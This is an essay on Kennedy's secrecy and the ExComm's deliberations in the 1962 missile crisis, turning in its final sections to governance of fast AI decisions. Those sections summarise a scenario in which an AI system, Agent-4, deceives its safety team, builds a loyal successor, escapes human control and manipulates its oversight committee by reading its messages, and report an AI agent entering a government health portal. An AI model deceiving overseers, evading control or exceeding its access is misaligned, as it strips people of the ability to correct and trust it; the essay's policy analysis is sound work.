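Kennedy could have spoken privately to two or three congressional leaders without recalling Congress. More than 500 members could not have returned to Washington unnoticed, and even a dozen leaders arriving at the White House would have attracted reporters. Fulbright had attended one of the private meetings before the Bay of Pigs, and Carter had briefed Saltonstall and Stennis individually within the past few days. Russell would have been easy to reach. In a telephone call of 10 October that Naftali and Zelikow published, Senator George Smathers told Kennedy that Russell had said he was "not much interested in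 going home anyway". Nobody can know whether Russell would have kept quiet for several days about a policy he thought too weak, though he did support the president in public after the speech.

### The order about the bombers

Kennedy had already shown another reason for keeping news about Cuba to himself. On 10 October, four days before the U-2 found the missiles, McCone brought him photographs of crates on the deck of a ship that had reached Havana early that month. Analysts believed the crates held IL-28 bombers. Naftali and Zelikow call the photographs the first hard evidence that the Soviets were delivering weapons that might count as offensive.

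According to McCone's memorandum of the conversation, in the CIA collection, Kennedy asked him to withhold the information at least until after the elections. If it got into the press, Kennedy said, "a new and more violent Cuban issue" would enter the campaign and seriously affect his "independence of action". McCone replied that it was too late to restrict the photographs, because the intelligence agencies and several military commands already had them and the CIA's bulletin would report them the next morning. Kennedy then asked him to word the report as a probability, since the pictures showed only crates, and McCone agreed.

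Kennedy also asked McCone to suppress all future information of this kind. McCone called the idea extremely dangerous, and they compromised. Members of the Intelligence Board could inform the Joint Chiefs, the secretaries and others who advised the president, but the operational commands would hear nothing unless one of those people told them.

Kennedy wanted to keep news of the bombers from American voters and politicians. Fear of the Soviets explains very little of the secrecy, because they knew what was in their own crates, and the crews may well have noticed the American aircraft that photographed the ships at low level. Kennedy does not seem to have thought the bombers very dangerous. According to the minutes of 20 October, he said that they did not particularly concern him and that the country must be prepared to live with them. The distinction between crates and aircraft did not last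 long. The National Security Archive (2012) published a U-2 photograph of 14 October that shows the Soviets unpacking IL-28s at San Julián airfield.

Kennedy may simply have been protecting his party in the election. But his phrase "independence of action" suggests he also expected a public outcry to push him into something he had not chosen. In the same conversation he said that they would have to do "something drastic about Cuba" and that he was looking forward to the Joint Chiefs' new plan, so he was not trying to avoid action altogether.

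The order shows that Kennedy regarded public knowledge as a threat to his freedom to decide, but it does not prove that this was why he kept Congress out six days later, when he had much better reasons for secrecy. He was still worried about that threat after the missiles were found. On the 20th he predicted that the domestic political heat after his broadcast would be "terrific", and asked what to tell people who wanted to know why he had not blockaded Cuba in July. After the speech he wanted McCone to brief only a few more members of Congress.

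In another remark from 10 October, Kennedy told Smathers that he did not want the members of Congress around, "particularly if this Cuban thing ever works out". This is weak evidence that he planned to act against Cuba while they were away, because nobody had photographed a missile yet. He was probably talking about James Donovan, a lawyer who was negotiating with Castro for the release of the Bay of Pigs prisoners. Several members disliked those negotiations. Kennedy also wanted Congress to finish its spending bills and go home to campaign.

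Kennedy probably kept the discovery of the missiles secret that week because he feared Soviet countermeasures. His dislike of domestic pressure probably better explains why two retired cabinet officers and several British intelligence officials learned of it before any member of Congress.

### How the ExComm moved from the strike to the blockade

The claim that the congressional leaders would have brought on a war also rests on what they said on 22 October, when several wanted an invasion and none of the recorded critics liked the blockade. They were reacting within about an hour of hearing the news. The ExComm made its choice after nearly five days of argument, so it is fairer to compare the leaders' reactions with the ExComm's in its own first hours.

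On the first morning, Robert Kennedy remembered, the general feeling was that an air strike on the missile sites could be the only course. He passed his brother a note saying that he now knew how Tojo, the Japanese prime minister, felt when planning Pearl Harbor. McNamara, who later defended the blockade, instead set conditions for an air strike, above all that it must come before the missiles could fire. He estimated that it might kill two or three thousand Cubans, but did not mention Soviet deaths in that estimate.

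Taylor wanted surprise, and Dillon thought a quick strike was less likely than a slow crisis to bring a Soviet response. Rusk set out both courses without choosing. Towards the end of the meeting, the president said that they were certainly going to take out the missiles, and left open only how much else to attack. Carter thought the missiles had to go "one way or another". According to Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the meeting ended with the understanding that the Pentagon would study a quick strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department studied how to avoid surprising the allies.

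After lunch Kennedy showed Stevenson the photographs. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, Kennedy supposed that the alternatives were "to go in by air and wipe them out" or to make the weapons inoperable in some other way. Stevenson urged him to try for a peaceful solution first. The same page reports that at the end of the first meeting eleven advisers favoured a blockade and nine a military strike. That count probably dates from later in the week, because on the morning of the 16th Taylor mentioned a blockade only as something to add to a strike, and Rusk spoke of isolating Cuba without one.

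The Joint Chiefs met in the afternoon and agreed to recommend surprise attacks on the missiles, airfields, torpedo boats, anti-aircraft sites and tanks, along with preparations for an invasion, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. But the commandant of the Marine Corps favoured an ultimatum first, and Taylor was not convinced that air strikes had to lead to an invasion.

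McNamara first presented a blockade as a separate option that evening. In the JFK Library transcript, he places it between diplomacy and an attack. The United States would declare open surveillance of Cuba, stop any more offensive weapons from arriving, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made an offensive move. He admitted that the plan had "major defects". Taylor reported that the commanders unanimously opposed bombing only the missiles. McNamara had just said that an attack on the three known sites would take less than a day, but Taylor expected the wider attack to last about five days.

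Taylor told the other chiefs on Friday morning that the president and his advisers had been leaning towards a blockade the night before. But later that morning five of the advisers argued for an air strike. Taylor told the chiefs that Rusk had two teams, and that Robert Kennedy was on the one preparing the case for an attack, with Dillon, Bundy, Acheson and McCone. By Saturday afternoon most of the advisers were willing to accept a blockade, at least as a first step.

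| Adviser | 16 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | Expected to bomb the missiles | Blockade, with a strike possible by Monday or Tuesday |
| Rusk | Undecided between a quick strike and a slower build-up of pressure | Blockade, with a strike only after the Russians and the allies had reacted |
| McNamara | Conditions for a strike in the morning; a blockade as one option in the evening | Blockade, followed by negotiation |
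| Taylor | Surprise strike, then a blockade | Strike |
| Dillon | Quick strike | Listed among the strike's supporters, but spoke of a strike 72 hours after a blockade |
| Robert Kennedy | Spoke of an invasion | Blockade first, then a strike if building continued |
| McCone | Away | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
| Stevenson | Peaceful solution first | Blockade, with an offer of American bases |

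Thompson, Gilpatric, Ball and Sorensen also spoke in favour of beginning with the blockade, or defended it against Taylor's objections. Bundy presented the plan for an air strike. McCone shifted during the meeting. Robert Kennedy introduced him as a supporter of Bundy's plan, but McCone later said he opposed an air strike, though he wanted to threaten one.

The advisers changed their minds for several reasons. The strike that attracted them on Tuesday morning grew steadily as the military planners worked on it, and by Saturday McNamara thought it would probably lead to an invasion. Rusk argued that a sudden attack had no legal or moral basis. Robert Kennedy liked beginning with a blockade because it avoided the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Perhaps most important, advisers who still wanted a strike could accept a blockade once they saw it as the first step.

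### Were the congressional leaders more warlike?

If first-day reactions are compared, the ExComm looks much less moderate than its reputation. Kennedy, his defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all began with the idea of bombing Cuba, and nobody at the first meeting argued for the policy they eventually chose. Kennedy decided against a strike over the objections of advisers who had also had a week to think.

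Some of the leaders still went further than most of the ExComm had on the 16th. Russell and Fulbright wanted an invasion, while Taylor warned on the first morning against getting American feet in "that deep mud in Cuba". Several leaders had been demanding tougher action since September, so their first reaction partly continued an old argument.

The congressional leaders were also answering a different question from the ExComm's. On 16 October the president wanted to know what his advisers would do, and they would have to carry out whatever he chose. On the 22nd he told the leaders what he had decided and asked for objections. A senator who demanded an invasion at half past five knew that the president was going on television at seven, so he could put a strong opinion on the record without having to plan the landings or answer for the casualties. He might have been more careful if he had been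 responsible for the invasion.

The sample is also small. Thirteen or more legislators attended the briefing, and Russell, Fulbright, Vinson and Hickenlooper pressed hardest. Mansfield, who had urged caution on 4 September, and Humphrey were also there, but neither man's view appears in the State Department's version of McCone's memorandum or in the quotations from the tape at History News Network.

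The advisers could be more alarming than any legislator. According to the minutes of 20 October, Taylor said he did not share McNamara's fear that the Soviets would use nuclear weapons against the United States if it used them in Cuba. The minutes do not record how the subject came up. No congressional leader is on record as suggesting that the United States use nuclear weapons first.

It is unclear whether more time would have changed the leaders' minds. Russell became less hostile within a day, but only after McCone had presented the blockade as a step towards stronger action. The Joint Chiefs had the same photographs and almost a week, and on Saturday they still preferred an air strike. Russell, who chaired the committee that oversaw them, might have listened to them more than to McNamara. Dillon and McCone, however, had wanted a strike and came to accept a blockade with a deadline. Russell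 would probably have ended up near McCone, wanting a blockade that led quickly to an attack.

The effect of an earlier briefing would have depended heavily on its date. If Kennedy had briefed congressional leaders on the 16th or 17th, Russell and Vinson would have joined the discussion while most of the advisers still favoured bombing. With two such powerful allies for the strike's supporters, Kennedy might have found it much harder to move away from his own first idea. By Saturday evening he had heard the arguments and made his choice, subject to a last talk with General Sweeney. A briefing then would have given the leaders two days to object and Kennedy a chance to use their objections, with much less risk of changing the main decision.

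The congressional leaders' influence would have come mainly from what they could do in public. Kennedy had little trouble saying no to the Joint Chiefs, who served under him, but Russell was not his subordinate. If Russell had gone home to Georgia and said that the president was about to do too little, Kennedy might have faced a public campaign for an invasion before he had announced anything. But Russell did not do this on Monday night, when he could have and the crisis was more dangerous.

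### What neither group knew

Both groups discussed an attack without knowing how large a Soviet force it would face. On Saturday McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000, and on Monday he told the leaders it was 8,000. The true number was about 42,000.

The Americans were also unsure whether the warheads had reached Cuba. On the 16th McNamara thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that none had. McCone acknowledged on the 20th that the government had no positive proof that they had arrived, although it had seen the Soviets building storage sites for them. Ball hoped that photographs might show there were no warheads in Cuba, in which case an effective blockade would keep the missiles useless. In fact the first warheads had arrived early in October.

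Some of the nuclear warheads in Cuba were for short-range weapons that could be used against a landing force. A Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, told a conference in Havana about these weapons in January 1992, with McNamara in the audience. When McNamara described an invasion to the congressional leaders in 1962, with about 90,000 men in the landings, he did not know that the defenders had nuclear weapons to use against them.

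These facts make every proposal for an invasion look worse, including the plans that Kennedy's government was preparing. They do not show that the ExComm had better judgment than the congressional leaders, because the ExComm had accepted the same low troop figure and given it to them. Fulbright's view that the Soviets would tolerate an attack on their men in Cuba was poor even if there were only 8,000 of them, and would have been absurd if he had known there were 42,000. The advisers who wanted a strike were relying on much the same hope.

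The ignorance strengthens one part of the case for secrecy. If an attack was more dangerous than anyone realised, anything that made one more likely was more dangerous too, including an early alliance between Russell and the supporters of the strike. But the weapons cannot have been Kennedy's reason for keeping the leaders out, because he did not know about them.

### Judgements of the group's reasoning

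The first people to judge how the crisis was handled had taken part in it. McNamara wrote in his introduction to *Thirteen Days* that the government performed better in the crisis than at any other time in his seven years in office, and gave much of the credit to Robert Kennedy. Macmillan, in the other introduction, praised the president for refusing to bargain at the expense of America's allies, evidently unaware that Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

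In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis offered a theory that supported the praise for the ExComm. He used "groupthink" for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives. The Bay of Pigs was one of his main examples, and the missile crisis was his example of a group of mostly the same people avoiding it. He thought Kennedy had learned from the earlier failure. The president encouraged his advisers to question matters outside their own departments, brought in outsiders, split the group into smaller ones and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely.

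The shift from Tuesday to Saturday fits Janis's account fairly well, and so does Rusk's division of the group into teams. But Janis wrote before anyone outside a small circle knew that Kennedy had recorded the meetings, and he relied heavily on memoirs by Kennedy's friends. Critics can also use his theory to argue that if outsiders improved the discussion, a senator with his own staff and voters might have improved it more than Acheson did.

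Acheson had a much lower opinion of the meetings. In a 1969 *Esquire* article responding to Robert Kennedy's memoir, he credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck". He complained that the discussions were repetitive and leaderless, and he still thought the United States should have bombed the missiles at once. He was defending advice that the president had rejected, which is a reason to treat his criticism with caution. But he had a point about luck, since a dangerous policy may turn out well and still be a bad policy. Later findings about the Soviet force suggest that bombing the missiles would have depended even more on luck.

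Sheldon Stern, who listened to the tapes for years, credits Kennedy much more than the ExComm with avoiding war. He argues that Kennedy repeatedly questioned the case for military action, most clearly on 27 October, when nearly everyone around him opposed the missile trade. This is persuasive for the second week but needs qualifying for the first, because Kennedy began by expecting to bomb the missiles and on the 20th still wanted plans for a strike within three days. If Stern is right, the congressional leaders could have done less harm in the meetings than Kennedy's defenders suppose, since a president who overruled most of his advisers could also have overruled Russell.

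In *Talk at the Brink* (2012), the sociologist David Gibson studied the tapes as conversations. The advisers all knew that a blockade would give the Soviets time to finish the missiles already in Cuba. If the blockade failed, the United States would have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire at its cities. Gibson concluded that the group could settle on the blockade only after it had stopped talking about this danger.

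On October 16 McNamara insisted that any air strike come before the missiles became operational. If the Americans saw a warhead at a working launcher, he said, he would strongly urge against an attack. On the 20th the National Security Council heard that sixteen missiles were already operational and could fire about eighteen hours after an order. McNamara then listed the disadvantages of the blockade but left out a serious one, that it might have to end in the kind of attack he had warned against four days earlier.

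Saturday's discussion did touch on the danger. Kennedy remarked that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. Rusk asked Taylor whether the United States dared to attack sites that could already fire, and Taylor answered that leaving them alone was the greater risk. McCone and Dillon both mentioned that the Cubans might launch the missiles. But nobody explained how a blockade followed by a strike, the combination that united the group, could satisfy McNamara's rule. Gibson has no tape of that meeting to analyse, but the minutes largely support his argument.

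Gibson's finding gives Kennedy's defenders their best argument, though not a flattering one. On Monday, Russell kept asking what the country would gain by waiting. If he had asked on Thursday, the advisers would have had to face a question they were learning to avoid. They might have found a better answer, perhaps by planning from the start to trade the missiles in Turkey. But they had reached the safer choice partly by not discussing its worst risk, so a more thorough discussion might also have convinced them that the country had to strike at once.

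### What further records could settle

Kennedy could probably have told a few leaders on the evening of October 20 without losing the blockade or giving the Soviets any useful advantage. Telling them on October 16 would have been much riskier, mainly because so many of his own advisers still wanted an air strike. On either date, telling them would have led to war only if the leaders had leaked the news or insisted on an attack, Kennedy had given way, and Khrushchev had responded with force. No document can establish that all of this would have happened.

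Some narrower questions may have answers. The State Department's editors note that the Kennedy Library also holds a shorter account of the leaders' meeting by General Clifton, Kennedy's military aide, which historians could compare with McCone's. The private papers of Russell, Fulbright and the Republican leaders might show what they thought in the following days, and whether they would have agreed to stay silent if asked. The record of the advisers' discussions has gaps that may be permanent. The editors of the transcripts have found no record of the talks at the State Department on the afternoon of 16 October, or of those that went on there until about eleven that night.

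Soviet records could show whether anyone in Moscow or Havana suspected before the 22nd that the Americans had found the missiles, and what plans existed for that case. The most useful discovery would be a note in which Kennedy, O'Brien or Bundy recorded why they scheduled the leaders' briefing for Monday afternoon and whether anyone had suggested Saturday.

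## What the episode implies for fast decisions about AI

Neustadt defended Kennedy by arguing that nuclear weapons had left only the president able to decide in time. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect time to run short in many other fields at once. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with very capable AI, use the missile crisis to show how little time there could be. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that governments may have to face a century's worth of hard decisions within a decade.

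### Why time might run short

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the available computing power increases about 2.5 times and each unit of it does about ten times more work. This matters little while people still do most of the research. But if AI systems matched the combined effort of all human researchers and the trend continued, a year later they would contribute about 25 times as much as the humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological development would then be likely to happen in less than ten years.

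The argument assumes that the trends last until AI systems catch up with human researchers, and that more research effort produces more results. On the first assumption, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of electricity. On the second, they concede that progress would be slower in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

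Even if they are right, a tenfold acceleration would cut the two years that a legislature might spend on a complicated law to about ten weeks, not to days. The case for deciding in days rests on emergencies, or on forecasts of much greater acceleration. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, is one such forecast. In it, by September 2027 an imaginary company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and AI research moves about 50 times faster than it otherwise would. At that pace, AI research would have made about ten months of ordinary progress during Kennedy's six days of deliberation. The writers chose the numbers because they found them plausible, so the scenario is not evidence that events will move this fast.

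Legislatures can also act faster than people expect when their members agree and the text is short. Congress passed the one-page Cuba Resolution within nine days of Rusk's testimony on it. It could probably state its aims on AI just as fast, but it would need much longer to write rules for inspecting companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even very capable AI might not shorten the negotiations much.

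### Who uses 1962

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had been discovered in ten years. On that timeline, the missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 31 hours is a tenth of thirteen days, but their twenty minutes is harder to reproduce. Kennedy took most of a day to answer the demand about Turkey, and a tenth of that would be closer to an hour. A more useful figure for judging the ExComm is the time between Bundy's news and Kennedy's broadcast, which would shrink from six days to about fifteen hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Robert Kennedy's belief that a decision within a day would have been far riskier, which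 the tape of the first day supports.

If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version in which technology advances at its historical rate but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to their worry that technology may accelerate while the people who must respond to it do not.

The passage uses 1962 only to illustrate a shortage of time. It does not mention the ExComm or Congress, and it neither recommends a small circle nor warns against one. Arkhipov's role in 1962 shows that the most dangerous decision in a crisis may fall to someone no committee is supervising.

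MacAskill and Moorhouse do worry about small groups elsewhere in the paper. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can desert them. They fear that a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would no longer need such people. They cite another Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people could seize power by keeping the strongest systems to themselves or by building secret loyalties into them. Kennedy's circle is a poor example of that danger, because he held office lawfully and needed thousands of sailors to carry out his blockade.

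The closest counterpart to the ExComm is the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which serves as a warning. The chapters on May to December 2027 compare the mood in Washington with "the worst part of the Cold War" but do not name the missile crisis. In September, the company's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving it. In October, a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House amends its contract with the company to create the committee, made up of company leaders and several government employees.

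The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 inside the company. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the humans lose control.

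Like the blockade, the chief executive's compromise is a middle course that a divided group could accept. But Kennedy could still order an air strike if the blockade failed, although a strike became more dangerous as the missiles became ready to fire. In the scenario, the compromise lets Agent-4 keep working on its successor, so within weeks it can no longer be stopped safely. The ExComm's example therefore supports a middle course only when the group can still change its mind afterwards.

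In the scenario's other ending, the AI obeys the committee, which uses its enormous power in a largely beneficial way. That outcome depends on who happens to be on the committee.

### How far the comparison holds

Kennedy's authority came from his election and Article II. A company's executives answer to a board and its investors, so they cannot reply, as Kennedy did, that they represent the whole country. Putting government employees on a joint committee would help only if they could overrule the company. *AI 2027* describes a committee where they sit beside the company's leaders and the company's view wins.

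A president who wanted to act against a company would also have a weaker legal position than Kennedy had against Cuba. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from running steel mills he had seized without authority from Congress during the Korean War. Officials in the scenario consider using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. A note concedes that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted. Katzenbach's claim that a president may take any military measures he needs does not cover a dispute with an American company about software.

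The comparison is also weakened by a difference in time pressure. Kennedy's deadline came from the missiles, whose progress he could follow in photographs, and his reason for haste ended when they were removed. A race between companies or countries has no such end, because a rival is always close behind. Schlesinger complained that presidents turned the exception of 1962 into a rule, and a permanent race would make that much easier.

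The people who announce such a deadline often benefit from it too. OpenBrain's leaders say they cannot stop because they are only two months ahead, but a two-week pause would use only about a quarter of that lead. They act as if they have no time, yet they have more than Kennedy did, and his advisers improved on their first idea partly because they kept talking.

Congress had made at least a vague statement about Cuba before the crisis. In the scenario, it speaks only after a newspaper report, and a contract created the committee that makes the decision. The real governments of 2026 compare worst on this point. Several legislatures had written rules about reporting AI incidents, but Congress had given Kennedy more than that, a public commitment to prevent a particular danger.

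The scenario contains a detail about notice that lawmakers could use. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only release to outsiders. The company can therefore use its best systems internally without telling the British government, and it does. Kennedy's allies were told late, but still before the navy stopped a ship.

### The Medicare portal

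On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

In 1962, eight days separated the U-2 flight from the briefing of the congressional leaders. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before the government knew what had happened, and 110 before the hearing. The largest part of that delay came before anybody at OpenAI knew, and lasted between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August the company found out. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but a rule requiring consultation with legislators would not have.

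The company then knew for 10 to 40 days before the government did, a delay comparable to Kennedy's six days of secrecy. Kennedy kept quiet on purpose, at first for good military reasons. The dates do not show whether OpenAI chose to wait or needed the time to establish the facts, and the difference matters greatly in judging its conduct. But nobody has suggested a military reason for silence, and a government whose own system is involved has a stronger claim to early notice than Congress had to a share in Kennedy's deliberations, because it can close the gap, check what the agent reached and warn other agencies.

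The main difference from 1962 is the position of the elected government. Kennedy knew before almost anyone else and decided whom to tell. In the Medicare case, a foreign company made that decision, and ministers were among the people waiting to hear. Parliament, like Congress in 1962, was told last, and it heard 26 days after the government did. That is longer than the two days Kennedy's navy waited before enforcing the blockade, but the agent had entered the portal months earlier, so members could only examine what others had already done.

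### The bodies and channels of autumn 2026

In the last week of September, President Donald Trump hosted the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House, where they signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as in effect letting the companies police themselves, much as if the Joint Chiefs had promised in 1962 to supervise their own plans. It may still be useful, because an outside auditor could see a problem that a company's managers would rather keep private, but it is voluntary, and the companies could leave whenever it became inconvenient.

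On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. The Associated Press lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The difference matters because Vance would be the only elected member.

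The four officials on the shorter list all hold posts that need Senate confirmation, so by that test the force compares well with the ExComm, where Bundy and Sorensen had never faced a vote. However, the force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, whose job needs no confirmation. Bundy held a similar position between the committee and the president. As in 1962, the Senate confirmed the officials for other work. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor was a managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Their experience could help the force understand the companies, but it could also make them slow to doubt what the companies tell them.

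The force has no obvious basis in statute. Trump announced it in a social media post, much as Kennedy created the ExComm by a memorandum that cited no law. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the executive order he had signed five days earlier was about terminology and told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A president doesn't need a statute to ask officials to coordinate, but he would need one if he wanted the force to give orders to companies.

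The force's first task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role of the federal government. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* gives a deadline of 120 days, which would be the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to STL.News, the force will also review how companies and agencies report AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The Associated Press account says the force will talk to consumers, religious organisations and companies, but mentions no duty to report to Congress.

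Trump's task force has four months to write a report, whereas ExComm met at ten every morning. Mint also points out that Trump promised a task force a month before he named its members, while Kennedy had his advisers in the Cabinet Room three hours after he saw the evidence. If an AI emergency happened during those four months, the people around the president might be quite different from the people on either list. Clayton, the task force's chairman, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express. That opinion is defensible, but it gives him a reason to doubt any advice to pause.

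The United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents that September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The obvious precedent is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the missile crisis. Such a line can prevent a misunderstanding between two governments, but neither has to tell its legislature about the messages sent over it.

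Legislatures have done more about reporting. A California law of September 2025 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within fifteen days of discovery. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state legislature will receive an anonymized yearly summary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

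Deadlines under both rules run from when the company learns of an incident, so neither rule would have helped with the first weeks of the Medicare case. California's definition also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it could exclude an agent that entered a government website and hurt nobody.

### What governments could borrow from 1962

The Cuba Resolution showed that a legislature can commit itself before an emergency, but that this achieves little if the text omits who decides and by what means. A better law would name the event that activates emergency powers, the official who may use them, the measures allowed and the date the powers lapse. Congress already had a model in its reserve measure of September 1962. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a "trigger point" for the start of the intelligence explosion, for example when AI systems have automated half the labour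 of machine learning researchers. They fear that without one, each advance would seem too small to act on.

The EU has gone some way towards this. As passed in 2024, the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act concerns models on the market, which leaves out those a developer uses only internally. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same gap keeps the British government uninformed.

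One objection is that lawmakers cannot describe an emergency they have never seen. A threshold such as half the labour of researchers would be hard to measure, and the company would hold the figures. Schlesinger's complaint about Congress approving hostilities without knowing the situation applies too, because a law loose enough to cover every danger would give the president unlimited discretion. The objection is weaker against a short pause that the government can lift than against drastic powers, for roughly the reason the unsigned memorandum of 19 October 1962 gave for preferring a blockade to an assault while regional approval was still uncertain. A legislature could authorise temporary measures in advance and require a further vote for anything lasting.

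Governments could also settle the membership of a crisis group before they need it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good reason for this in another context. They argue that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take control of the government, because nobody knows who would be in it. Once some people can see that they stand to gain, they will resist any limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse also observe that officials choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. Kennedy's seven personal choices for the ExComm included his brother and two members of his staff.

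A list of offices drawn up beforehand might have left out the man Kennedy most needed, Llewellyn Thompson, who knew Khrushchev but held a roving ambassadorship that few drafters would have thought of. A fixed list also does not make a president rely on the people on it, as the secret promise on Turkey showed. The rule would have to let the president add anyone he wanted but require him to show certain people the final choice before he made it.

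It is harder to say whether company leaders should be members of such a committee. They know the systems best, and officials who excluded them might misjudge the danger as badly as the ExComm misjudged the Soviet force in Cuba. But company leaders could give evidence without having a vote. If OpenBrain's leaders had only briefed the committee in *AI 2027*, the government employees would have had to decide for themselves, though they might have been just as afraid of losing to China.

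Of the proposals, the record of 1962 most directly supports briefing a few legislators early, since Kennedy could probably have told some leaders on the Saturday and still imposed the blockade. American law already has a version of this. For the most sensitive covert operations, a president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each house and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.

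Its critics can reply that eight people who may not talk to their colleagues or staff can do very little with what they hear, and that the White House could later cite their silence as consent. The members might also push the president towards a worse decision, as Russell and Fulbright tried to do. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, many members of Congress want to stop AI altogether, so nobody can predict whether consultation would make a government bolder or more cautious. These criticisms are fair, but they are reasons to give the members more support, including a technical adviser cleared to hear the same evidence and a right to put their objections in writing.

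Secrecy is also harder to justify when the danger is an accident at a company than when a hostile power has missiles within range. Legislators should expect a specific reason for it, such as a flaw that criminals could exploit before engineers repair it, and a date when that reason will no longer apply.

Historians can check the memoirs only because Kennedy taped meetings, and the extent of what the memoirs left out is a reason to keep full records. However, Kennedy controlled the switch, the decisive weekend went unrecorded, and the public waited decades to hear the tapes. An AI crisis group would need an independent custodian who could not turn the recorder off, and a legislative committee with a right to the records within months, much as Congress gave itself the right to see international agreements.

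People speak less freely when they know that others will hear them. Janis praised Kennedy for leaving the room so that his advisers would argue openly, but a recorder they knew about would have kept recording after he left. Members might move the real discussion to a car or a private telephone. Delaying the release of recordings would ease this, because most officials worry more about press coverage the following week than about what historians will write later.

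An AI system may be able to read the deliberations of the committee deciding what to do about it, whereas the Soviets had no such access to the Cabinet Room. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. Its successor learns to manage the Oversight Committee partly from the company's messages and email, and makes sure the committee never sees the kind of evidence that would lead it to stop. A committee that suspected the system it was discussing would have to keep its minutes on paper or on a machine the system could not reach.
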